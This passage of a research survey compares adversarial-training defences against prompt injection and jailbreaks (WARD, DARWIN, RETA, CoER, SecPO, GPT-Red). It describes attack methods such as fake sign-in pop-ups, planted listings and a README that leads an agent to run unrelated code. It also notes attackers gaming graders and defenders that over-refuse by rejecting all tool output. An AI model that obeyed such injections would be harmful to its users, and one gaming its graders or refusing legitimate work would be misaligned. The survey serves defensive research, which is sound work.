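The adaptive test also used the same attacker, Gemini-3-Flash, and the same procedure as training. The comparison doesn't include a guard that received equally long reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, so some of the gain could come from extra training rather than adversarial training. The ablation doesn't include false positive rates, so the third stage may have made the guard more likely to flag pages in general.

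In one of the remaining failures, a user asks for a list of used bicycles in Berlin for under 200 euros. The attacker added a recommendation box with ten invented listings in exactly the format requested. The agent could return these without searching, and WARD let the page through. Like the attacks that beat DataSentinel on sentiment analysis, the box is meant to corrupt the answer without changing the task. Cao and colleagues accept that a guard strict enough to catch it would also flag genuine recommendation boxes.

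### The PIArena comparison

The hardest test of WARD in its own paper used PIArena, an evaluation framework for prompt injection. Its 1,700 samples come from 13 datasets of tasks unrelated to web pages, such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. The attacker, GPT-5.1, kept a population of candidate injections and rewrote the promising ones based on the defence's responses. WARD received the text as if it were HTML, with no screenshot.

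| Attack success | DataSentinel | PromptGuard | WARD-0.8B | WARD-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions on short passages) | 78% | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Dolly (closed questions) | 84% | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Natural Questions (with retrieved passages) | 37% | 99% | 7% | 6% |
| LCC (code completion) | 21% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| HotpotQA (long version) | 11% | 89% | 6% | 6% |
| Qasper (research papers) | 4% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
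| Passage retrieval | 0% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Published average, all 13 datasets | 45.7% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

DataSentinel's 13 published rates actually average 44.7%. Weighting every sample equally raises the average to about 53%, because DataSentinel did worst on the four datasets that have twice as many samples as the rest. Neither correction changes the ranking.

The result is impressive for a guard trained on web pages, and it answers one objection to the earlier adaptive test, since both the attacker and its method were new to WARD. But Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and give no false positive rates. DataSentinel's low attack success rates on long texts may only reflect its tendency to flag long documents even when they are clean. WARD's low FPR on WebArena may not carry over to this comparison, because a bare document with no screenshot is an unusual input for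 WARD and may look suspicious.

The rival detectors were also at a disadvantage. PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the smaller WARD. Neither PromptGuard nor DataSentinel was trained against an attacker that rewrites whole injections, and DataSentinel's attacker only swapped tokens. In the web-page tests, text-only detectors couldn't read screenshots, so DataSentinel's 0% recall on VPI is weak evidence about its design. PIArena is fairer in this respect because all its inputs are text.

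### An outside test with ordinary-looking pop-ups

In November 2026, an outside group tested WARD on attacks that contained no suspicious instruction. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups that looked like everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to a page or download that the attacker controlled.

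WARD barely reduced the success of fixed pop-up attacks that Zhang and colleagues had not adapted to it. With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs against an agent that used both screenshots and page elements, and in 92.0% against an agent that used screenshots alone. With the larger WARD, the rates were 87.0% and 91.5%. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the pop-ups to WARD, the rates rose to 92.0% and 96.1%.

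The pop-ups are closer to phishing than to the injections in WARD's training data, and the guard may not have received the information needed to detect them. The address behind the button appeared in the HTML but not in the screenshot. Cao and colleagues describe reducing the HTML to its text and tag names, which would probably remove the address. The guard would then be unable to distinguish a malicious sign-in notice from a genuine one, as with text c in the earlier worked example.

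Zhang and colleagues also retrained the larger WARD on their attack pages. To measure false alarms, they used the same pop-up pages but replaced the attacker's text with a legitimate notice and removed the malicious link.

| Type of agent | Compromised, original WARD | Compromised, retrained | False alarms, original | False alarms, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and page elements | 87.0% | 0% | 1.1% | 76.7% |
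| Screenshots only | 91.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 38.9% |

Retraining stopped every attack but made the guard unusable on pages with pop-ups. False alarms also rose from 0% to more than 40% on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, VPI-Bench. This is the same trade-off as for text c. But Zhang and colleagues mention only attack pages in the retraining data. If they included no benign pop-ups, the guard had no examples to learn the difference from, and a better mixture might have done less harm. The attacks it stopped also seem to come from the pages used for retraining, so the result doesn't show that the guard would catch new malicious pop-ups.

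### HASTE: mining the detector's mistakes

WARD uses a language model to work out why an attack failed. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, January 2026) describes a simpler procedure that collects successful attacks and generates more like them. The paper applies it to a published prompt injection detector built from DeBERTa, a small language model. In each round, GPT-4o reads five malicious prompts and writes a new one. The detector then labels the new prompts, and the malicious ones it misses become examples for the next round. All five examples are earlier misses in the strictest setting, compared with two in a balanced setting.

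IRGAN's generator also concentrated on examples the discriminator was getting wrong. But HASTE trains no generator, which makes it more like Deshpande and Khapra's Single-D, which selected its own hard negatives. Chen and colleagues cite hard-example mining in computer vision as their precedent.

They compared mining with plain generation and with paraphrasing by a small language model. The first column of figures gives the original detector's accuracy on the prompts from round ten. The other columns give the retrained detector's accuracy on a held-out test set, after retraining on the prompts collected by round five or round ten. The original detector scored 82.1% on the test set.

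| How the prompts were produced | Original detector, round ten | Retrained at round five | Retrained at round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 93.5% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 66.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Strict mining | 55.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Strict mining and paraphrasing | 31.8% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

By round five, mining gave much better training data than plain generation, but paraphrasing alone did just as well. Training on the prompts that fooled the original detector most did not produce a better detector. By round ten, the last three methods differed by about three prompts in a thousand.

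Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector trained on mined prompts may be more robust in ways that their test set is too easy to show. They could be right. A new round of mining against the retrained detectors would test this, but they report none. The mining always targeted the original detector, so the attacks adapted to a detector that did not change.

The 31.8% figure also overstates how well the attacks evaded detection. Half the prompts in each round were benign, and Chen and colleagues paraphrased those too, so both false alarms and missed attacks could lower accuracy. In a separate test on heavily altered prompts, the original detector still caught at least 92% of each type of attack but let through only 27.6% of the benign prompts.

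Retraining, too, mostly reduced false alarms. On the unaltered test set, accuracy on benign prompts rose from 70.4% to as much as 90.3%, which still leaves a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. Accuracy on each type of attack rose by no more than 6.2 percentage points. On the altered prompts, the most improved detectors correctly passed 90.3% of benign inputs, but their detection rates for some types of attack fell by up to 10 points.

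It is hard to judge how many of the generated attacks were real. A language model scored GPT-4o's response to each prompt from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and 65% of the first batch scored 1, because the prompt was harmless or GPT-4o refused it. Chen and colleagues give the minimum score for keeping a prompt as 2 in one place and 1 in another, and a minimum of 1 would remove nothing.

### A matched comparison in DARWIN

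*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared adversarial training with equally long training on a fixed set of attacks, a comparison missing from WARD's ablation. Its guard detects harmful requests and jailbreaks. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) had already used a two-player game to synthesise training data for a guardrail. DARWIN's attacker, like WARD's, uses a fixed model. It has a pool of written strategies for disguising a request, which grows from 50 to 200 as the system finds new strategies, combines old ones and tests them on a small language model.

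The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, a model with 8 billion parameters, and trains for 20 rounds. Qi and colleagues trained each variant below on the same number of samples with the same budget, then averaged the share of harmful prompts it caught across nine benchmarks.

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks, made in advance with all 200 strategies | 89.6% |
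| New attacks each round, 100 unchanging strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, 200 unchanging strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Growing pool with feedback (full DARWIN) | 95.0% |

About half of the total gain came from training on a fixed set of attacks. Using the same 200 strategies to generate new attacks against the current guard added 2.9 points, and letting the strategies evolve in response to the guard added another 2.5. Adding strategies without that feedback did slightly worse than keeping the original 200, so the feedback matters more than the number of strategies.

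This is the best evidence from 2026 that training against an adaptive opponent improves a detector more than training on the same amount of fixed data. The evidence would be stronger with false positive rates for every variant and with repeated runs, since Qi and colleagues list a single random seed.

The attack success rate during training is a poor substitute for such a comparison, because it also depends on how strong the attacks are. *CoDeL* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together against prompt injection, reports that attack success fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. Against a fixed set of attacks, which was easier to defend against, it fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, and then to zero once the defender had learned to block them all. When only the attacker was trained, attack success rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

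DARWIN is also unusual in that its attacker disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, trying to make the guard flag the harmless ones. A separate model checks that each rewritten prompt keeps its original intent. Harmless prompts make up 450 of the 500 examples in each round. Qi and colleagues measured the effect on PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions, and on the benign part of JailbreakBench, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

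| Version | PIQA questions passed | JailbreakBench benign requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full DARWIN | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Benign prompts left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No benign prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

When trained without benign prompts, the guard flagged more than 40% of ordinary questions. It still flagged nearly a fifth when the benign prompts were included but not disguised, probably because it had learned to treat disguises as a sign of harm. Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one.

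Qi and colleagues also held some attack families out of training. At the start, when the pool held 50 strategies, the guard passed 54% of these attacks as safe. The final guard passed 26%, compared with 49% when the pool did not grow. These test prompts did not adapt to the guard. When DARWIN's attacker could adapt, with up to 60 tries per request, it succeeded at least 92% of the time against released models from LSA and MAGIC, two earlier co-evolution projects that train the language model itself to refuse.

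## 2025 to 2026: Keeping the training stable when both players are large models

Most of the evidence about training two large models against each other comes from projects like LSA and MAGIC, which harden the language model itself instead of training a separate detector. The attacker's side carries over to detectors almost unchanged, because an attack generator needs variety, a validity check and a reward it can learn from with either kind of defender.

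The defender's side carries over less well, because a detector only gives a verdict, whereas a hardened agent has to ignore an injection and still use the rest of the same email or web page. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on AgentDojo, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The detector PromptGuard cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 46.19% to 0.24%. But the agent then completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, about half as many as with no defence, because the detector discarded the whole flagged tool output. A hardened version of the same model completed 58.10%. For a hardened agent, the nearest equivalent of a detector's false alarm is abandoning a task that contains no injection.

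### Attackers that learn nothing or repeat themselves

An attack generator usually receives a reward of 1 if the target model carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't. *PISmith* (2026) uses this reward and a version of GRPO, the method WARD uses for its guard, to train a language model to write injections. As with the guard, a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds against a well-defended model, about 86% of groups of 15 attempts will contain no success.

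Rare successes also leave gaps in the defender's training data. In PIPETTE's experiments, PISmith and another generator, RL-Hammer, attacked Llama-3.1-8B on 560 training tasks. Each succeeded at least once on only about a quarter of those tasks, and the rest contributed no attacks.

One remedy is to train the attacker on successful attacks before starting reinforcement learning. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their attacker on 3,995 conversations in which stronger models had attacked successfully. This raised its success rate against an undefended model from 38.80% to 49.55%. The attacker was already succeeding fairly often before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning would have stalled without it.

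An attacker that succeeds tends to repeat itself, because an old attack earns as much reward as a new one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this in a pilot for RETA, the system they present in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They added RL-Hammer's attacks to the training data for Qwen3-4B, and most of those attacks followed two templates. The retrained model did worse than the original against one unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

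The same team later found in PIPETTE that a more successful attacker can produce worse training data. PISmith broke Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the training tasks, while RL-Hammer broke it on 33.39%. But the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks still succeeded 47.5% of the time against the defender trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also did worse in two of the three other comparisons, but each test had only 40 cases, and those differences were only one or two cases.

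Both generators already had some protection against repetition. RL-Hammer can give its generator a bonus for varying the wording of its attacks, but the generator got the bonus by changing the letter case or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, but mostly stops doing so once its attacks begin to succeed.

### RETA's strategy dictionary

RETA rewards new strategies instead of new wording. For each injection, an auxiliary language model writes a short explanation of how the text redirects the agent. One strategy is to pretend the current task is finished and then reset the instructions. Another is to disguise the attacker's task as an item on the agent's to-do list.

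An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector x_i. Dictionary learning then looks for a small set of basic strategies from which it can approximately rebuild all the vectors:

$$\min_{V,\,a} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \|x_i - V a_i\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i \|a_i\|_1$$

Each column of V represents a basic strategy, and a_i lists how much of each strategy goes into explanation i. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. An attack that combines two known strategies is then represented as a mixture of them rather than as a new strategy.

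When the generator writes another injection, RETA finds the strategies that best rebuild its explanation. A language model judges from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack, and the diversity reward is

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4}$$

A familiar trick rated 5 earns nothing, and one rated 2 earns 0.75. Every 50 steps, RETA rebuilds the dictionary and adds the successful attacks rated 1 or 2. Without these updates, the generator could keep earning the bonus for a single new strategy indefinitely. Earlier entries stay in the dictionary, so the generator can't regain the bonus by returning to an old trick.

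An injection can receive this reward even when it fails. RETA reduces this problem by giving attack success more weight. PIPETTE, which uses a similar dictionary, gives the bonus only for successful attacks, so broken text receives nothing.

RETA first trains the attacker against a frozen copy of the target model. It then trains the defender on the attacks that succeeded, with separate rewards for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and reasoning about whether each planned action serves the user's request. Neither player's opponent changes during training, which rules out the cycling seen in earlier games, but the attacker never looks for weaknesses in the improved defender.

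To test the diversity reward, He and colleagues trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each of five successive phases of the attacker's training. Without the reward, an unfamiliar attack succeeded in 20.0% of cases after the first phase and 25.0% after the fifth. With the reward, its success rate fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. The trend favours the reward, but the final rates differ by only five percentage points, and the rate with the reward started much higher.

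They also compared the full method with simpler versions on Qwen3-4B. The adaptive attack was an evolutionary search that rewrote injections in response to the defender.

| Training | Success of unfamiliar fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Same, on the generator's attacks | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
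| Full RETA | 2.90% | 7.50% | 60.8% |

Generated attacks account for most of the improvement, and the reasoning and separate rewards recover most of the lost tasks. The adaptive test again had 40 cases, so the last two rows differ by four cases on that test. The 4.19% figure may be wrong, because it also appears in another of the paper's tables for a different training method, where the figure for tasks completed under attack is identical too. These rows also don't isolate the effect of the diversity reward, because every run with generated attacks used it.

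RETA cut the average success rate of six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B from 32.1% to 2.92%. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on simple fixed injections, reached 12.5%. But the Meta-SecAlign model completed 69.2% of users' tasks under those attacks, compared with 55.8% for the RETA model.

### Defenders that refuse too much

Some of those tasks were lost because the agent was too cautious. He and colleagues found sessions in which the agent refused to use anything a tool had returned, even when the user's task depended on it. A detector that became equally cautious would flag every tool output.

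Training a model to resist attacks can sharply reduce its ability to complete ordinary tasks. In PIPETTE's experiments, supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of clean tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.21% to 15.46%, even though the training data included clean tasks. With reinforcement learning on the same attacks, the share was 29.90%. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for completing the user's task safely and 0 for everything else, so an agent that resisted the attack but gave up on the task scored the same as one that obeyed the attacker.

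CoER gives its defender a reward of 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 for carrying out the attacker's task. Suppose an agent always finishes the task unless the attack succeeds, which happens with probability c. Attempting the task then has an average reward of 1 − 2c, so refusing, at −0.2, is better only when attacks succeed more than 60% of the time. If the reward for failing safely were 0, that threshold would drop to 50%. Similarly, the weight on benign errors in a detector's objective affects how likely an attack must be before flagging a prompt is the better choice.

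PIPETTE goes further and gives feedback on each token. During training, the developer knows exactly which part of the data is the injection. The system can therefore compare how likely each token y_j of the agent's response would be if the prompt told the agent to ignore the injection or to obey it:

$$r(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid \text{context, ignore the injection})}{\pi(y_j \mid \text{context, obey the injection})}$$

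A token that is eight times as likely under the first instruction gets a reward of log 8, about 2.1, before clipping. Tokens in a call that sends money to the attacker would usually get a negative reward. Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.24% of clean tasks after PIPETTE's full training, compared with 35.05% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same attacks. The difference is six tasks out of 97, and the token-level reward may not account for all of it, because PIPETTE also added a warm-up and a reward for reasoning.

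### Rewards earned through grading errors

An attacker trained on an automatic grade will also learn to exploit the grader. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this happening to an attack generator at OpenAI. In one exercise, the defender's system prompt banned Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this. A defender trained on such attacks could learn to refuse harmless requests from Chinese speakers.

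They rejected attacks that broke the rules of the exercise, for example by changing parts of the data that a real attacker couldn't control. For jailbreaks, they also rejected prompts that already contained the forbidden information and only asked for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

Simple text checks can be unreliable too. The SEP benchmark counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the model's response. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found that this check would count the word "cat" inside "indicate". They inspected 1,024 responses by hand and found 67 that the check had wrongly counted as successful attacks. Requiring nine separate verdicts from language models to agree removed all 67 errors without missing a real success, but getting nine verdicts per attempt would take a lot of compute during training.

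Even accurate grading can reward the wrong behaviour. Some of RETA's defenders correctly wrote that an injected request was untrusted but carried it out anyway. One reward scored the model's written reasoning and another scored the safety of the whole session, so neither measured whether each action followed from the reasoning before it.

### CoER: evolving both players, then refining one

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to resist earlier ones. CoER therefore keeps old versions of both players. In its joint stage, the current attacker and defender train against each other and against frozen earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker can inject text several times during one task and revise it after seeing what the agent did. The defender also trains on fixed attacks and clean tasks.

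In a third stage, CoER refines the defender. It runs the saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and keeps the sessions in which these models resisted the attack and finished the task. It then trains the defender with ordinary supervised learning on 5,760 successful sessions, some of which contain no triggered attack.

Adaptive attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time against the undefended model, Qwen3.5-9B. Joint training lowered this rate to 25.8%, and refinement lowered it to 0.2%. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 54.8% after joint training and to 76.2% after refinement. Refinement improved both measures more than joint training did, and Zhang and colleagues ran a matched experiment to test whether the joint stage had helped the refinement.

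| Model before refinement | Attacks used to collect the demonstrations | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Fixed | 15.00% | 58.97% |
| Undefended | From the evolved attackers | 5.98% | 66.98% |
| Co-evolved | Fixed | 9.01% | 65.04% |
| Co-evolved | From the evolved attackers | 0.25% | 75.40% |

Co-evolution produced a stronger starting defender and attackers that drew out better demonstrations, and both were useful. But in the first row, learning from strong models without co-evolution did better than joint training alone.

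The 0.2% doesn't hold for every attacker. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, adaptive attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded 37.4% of the time against the undefended model, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after refinement. Nearly all the gain in resistance to these attacks came from joint training, although refinement did help the agent finish more tasks safely. The refined defender may have learned to handle CoER's kind of attack especially well.

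Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it, and the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is encouraging, but the attacker could have stalled, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has almost no reward to learn from. A search with more attempts or richer feedback might do better.

RETA's and CoER's results can't be compared directly because they come from different models, attackers and tasks. RETA's schedule is simpler and doesn't need a stronger teacher model. CoER's schedule can find weaknesses that appear only after the defender has changed, but it needs three stages in sequence, pools of old opponents and demonstrations from better models.

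### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI has trained both players together on a far larger scale. GPT-Red, its attack generator, started as GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of defenders that were also learning. The attacker can test drafts on the defender, read the response and revise before it submits a final attack. This reduces the problem of rare rewards, because the attacker can use the response to a failed draft to improve the next one. The defender earns its reward by resisting the final attack and completing the original task.

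With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each.

The players didn't appear to cycle through the same strategies. In a smaller experiment on making models break a developer's rules, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers also beat nearly every saved version of the defender more often than earlier attackers did. If the attacker had been cycling through old strategies, some earlier attackers should have done better against some of those versions.

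GPT-Red then wrote attacks for training GPT-5.6, a released model. Earlier generators had contributed to each main release since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Over several releases, this amounts to slow alternation, in which new models provide a stronger starting point for the next attacker. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red out of its products so that outsiders can't use it.

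The announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes the user's message. GPT-5.6 Sol trained against GPT-Red, and testing a model against the attacker it trained with tends to overstate its robustness. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which also trains the two players jointly, found its defender relatively robust to its own attacker and notes that this is expected.

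GPT-5.6 resisted fewer attacks in harder tests. Wallace and colleagues held out whole types of task and the strongest half of a set of successful attacks, and the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these groups. Some of the remaining failures come from grading noise. In another test, on unfamiliar scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts, and human-written attacks from the same competition all failed. OpenAI says that ordinary capabilities didn't suffer and that it checked for excessive refusals, but the announcement doesn't include refusal rates.

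Attackers with more attempts can still get through the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models in November 2026. Gemini 4 Argon was itself the most robust of them, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

### SecPO: changing what the defender is compared with

SecPO is a way to train a model to ignore injections, and it addresses a problem in the defender's loss. Meta-SecAlign trains on pairs of responses to an injected input x_inj. The better response, y_w, answers the user, and the worse one, y_l, obeys the attacker. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives to response y on input x. The model's preference for the better response is then

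$$m(x) = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

and Meta-SecAlign's loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - m_{\text{undef}}(x_{\text{inj}})\,]\big)$$

where β is a constant, θ marks the model in training and "undef" marks the undefended model it started as. In theory, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for good responses minus a penalty for moving away from the undefended model. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. On an injected input, however, the undefended model tends to obey the attacker, so the penalty pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

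An ideal model would respond to an injected input as if the injection weren't there, and would respond to clean inputs x_clean just as the undefended model does. Together, these two requirements give

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Nobody has the ideal model, but the developer made each injected input from a clean one and can run the undefended model on the clean input. SecPO therefore replaces m_undef(x_inj) with m_undef(x_clean) and keeps the rest of the loss unchanged.

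The change affects how much each example influences the model's updates. Suppose that on clean data, the log-probability of the good response exceeds that of the bad one by a margin of 25, and that an injection lowers this margin to −15. Partway through training, the margin on the injected input has risen to 15. DPO measures this against the starting value of −15, which gives a gain of 30. With β = 0.1, the example's weight in the next update is σ(−3), or about 0.05, so it has little further effect on training. SecPO measures the margin against the clean value of 25, which gives a shortfall of 10 and a weight of σ(1), or about 0.73. The examples that the injection affected most therefore keep more of their influence under SecPO.

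SecPO also trains on much stronger attacks than Meta-SecAlign does. For each example, one language model proposes eight injections, the current defender responds to them, and another model scores the results. The best injection and the feedback guide the next round. After 30 rounds, the defender trains on the best of 240 attempts. SecPO's attacker is a search, as in DataSentinel, but it rewrites whole sentences instead of swapping tokens.

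Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the attacks from that of the loss. They tested each model on injected instructions, using an evolutionary search with up to 800 attempts per case.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Qwen3.6-27B, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, DPO loss (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Searched attacks, DPO loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Searched attacks, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

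Both changes helped, but which mattered more depended on the model and the test. Against attacks from PISmith, for example, searched attacks alone cut Qwen's failures from 94.0% to 6.5%, and the new loss cut them to 1.8%. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within a point of the undefended models' scores.

On AgentDojo, the same kind of search succeeded in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%) against the Qwen model trained with SecPO, compared with 63 (78.8%) for Meta-SecAlign and 65 (81.3%) with no defence. Meta-SecAlign thus appeared to give almost no protection against an attacker with 800 attempts, although it had looked fairly strong in RETA's tests on a smaller model. Some of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's. In another benchmark, the agent read in a project's README file that the project's tests would pass only if it wrote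 and ran an unrelated piece of code, and it did so.

The 8.8% is weaker evidence about two-player training than it seems. Only the Llama model trained against new attacks found by searching against its current version. The Qwen model trained on the attacks saved from Llama's run, a fixed set that was still much stronger than Meta-SecAlign's.

The SecPO paper, published in October 2026, claimed that nobody in the literature had reported success in using adversarial training against prompt injection. However, RETA had reported such a success in June, OpenAI in July and CoER in September. SecPO's related-work section calls CoER concurrent and describes industrial methods as proprietary, which explains part of the discrepancy. A strict definition of adversarial training, in which every step must attack the latest version of the defender, would also exclude RETA. But it would exclude SecPO's own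 Qwen result too, and it would not exclude CoER's joint stage. DataSentinel had already trained a detector against optimised attacks in 2025. There is a good case for a narrower claim, that SecPO offers an open and fairly affordable method that holds up against hundreds of attempts.

SecPO's loss only works for models that write responses, so most detectors can't use it directly. The idea behind it may still be useful. A developer who penalises a guard for moving away from its earlier version should probably apply the penalty on clean inputs, but not on attacks the earlier version missed.

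### What the training costs

SecPO's search for the Llama model involves about 4.6 million attempted injections. The run took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, or 288 processor-hours, and there were also fees for the models that wrote and scored the attacks. Training the larger Qwen model on the saved attacks took 56 processor-hours. Chen and colleagues have released these attacks, so other developers can skip the search.

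Training the attacker takes even more computation. Wallace and colleagues used about as much for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Smaller groups have to use less. RETA stops each stage at 250 steps, and CoER uses PPO with a separate value-predicting network for each player because GRPO took seven to eight times as long per step. The computation required also limits testing, which is why so many of the adaptive results above come from only 40 or 80 cases.

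### How well the remedies work

Wallace and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for updating both players. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning. Defenders improved fastest and became most robust against the attacker that kept learning. In CoER, joint training without any old opponents reduced attack success to 28.1%, compared with 31.0% for a defender trained only on fixed attacks. It also raised the share of tasks completed safely from 46.7% to 52.9%.

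The evidence for keeping archives of old opponents is weaker. In a single run of CoER's joint stage, the defender completed 51.73% of tasks safely with no archive and 52.15% when it also faced old attackers, a difference of about five tasks in 1,187. Giving both players old opponents raised the figure to 54.09%. Training against old defenders seems to have helped the attacker more than training against old attackers helped the defender. The attacker's success rate against the undefended model was 65.65% with both archives and 58.20% when only the defender had one. Forgetting may be a smaller problem than designers fear, or CoER's mixture of fixed attacks may already have prevented much of it.

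PIPETTE tests diversity rewards better than RETA does because it compares three attack generators on the same training tasks. When Qwen3-4B was trained on attacks from the generator with the strategy dictionary, the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks worked in 20.0% of cases after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training. Training on attacks from the better of the other two generators gave 27.5% and 12.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding rates were 10.0% and 5.0% with the strategy dictionary, and 25.0% and 15.0% with the better of the other two. PIPETTE cautions that the sets of attacks also differed in size and sampling. Size alone probably doesn't explain the differences, since training on PISmith's larger sets mostly gave worse results than training on RL-Hammer's.

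Defenders need benign training data, but it is not always enough. DARWIN's guard flagged over 40% of everyday questions when trained without it. In PIPETTE's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its ability to complete clean tasks even though its training data included them. CoER's final defender, which learned from complete demonstrations of successful work, finished 80.5% of clean tasks, compared with 77.9% for the undefended model.

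Frozen opponents make training simpler, and RETA and PIPETTE both reached low attack success rates with attacks collected against a frozen model. However, the attacker may specialise in beating that one opponent. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker without updating its opponent, it did well mainly against that opponent and was more likely to collapse into a few strategies. A varied group of frozen defenders reduces this risk, and RETA and PIPETTE used a diversity reward for the same purpose.
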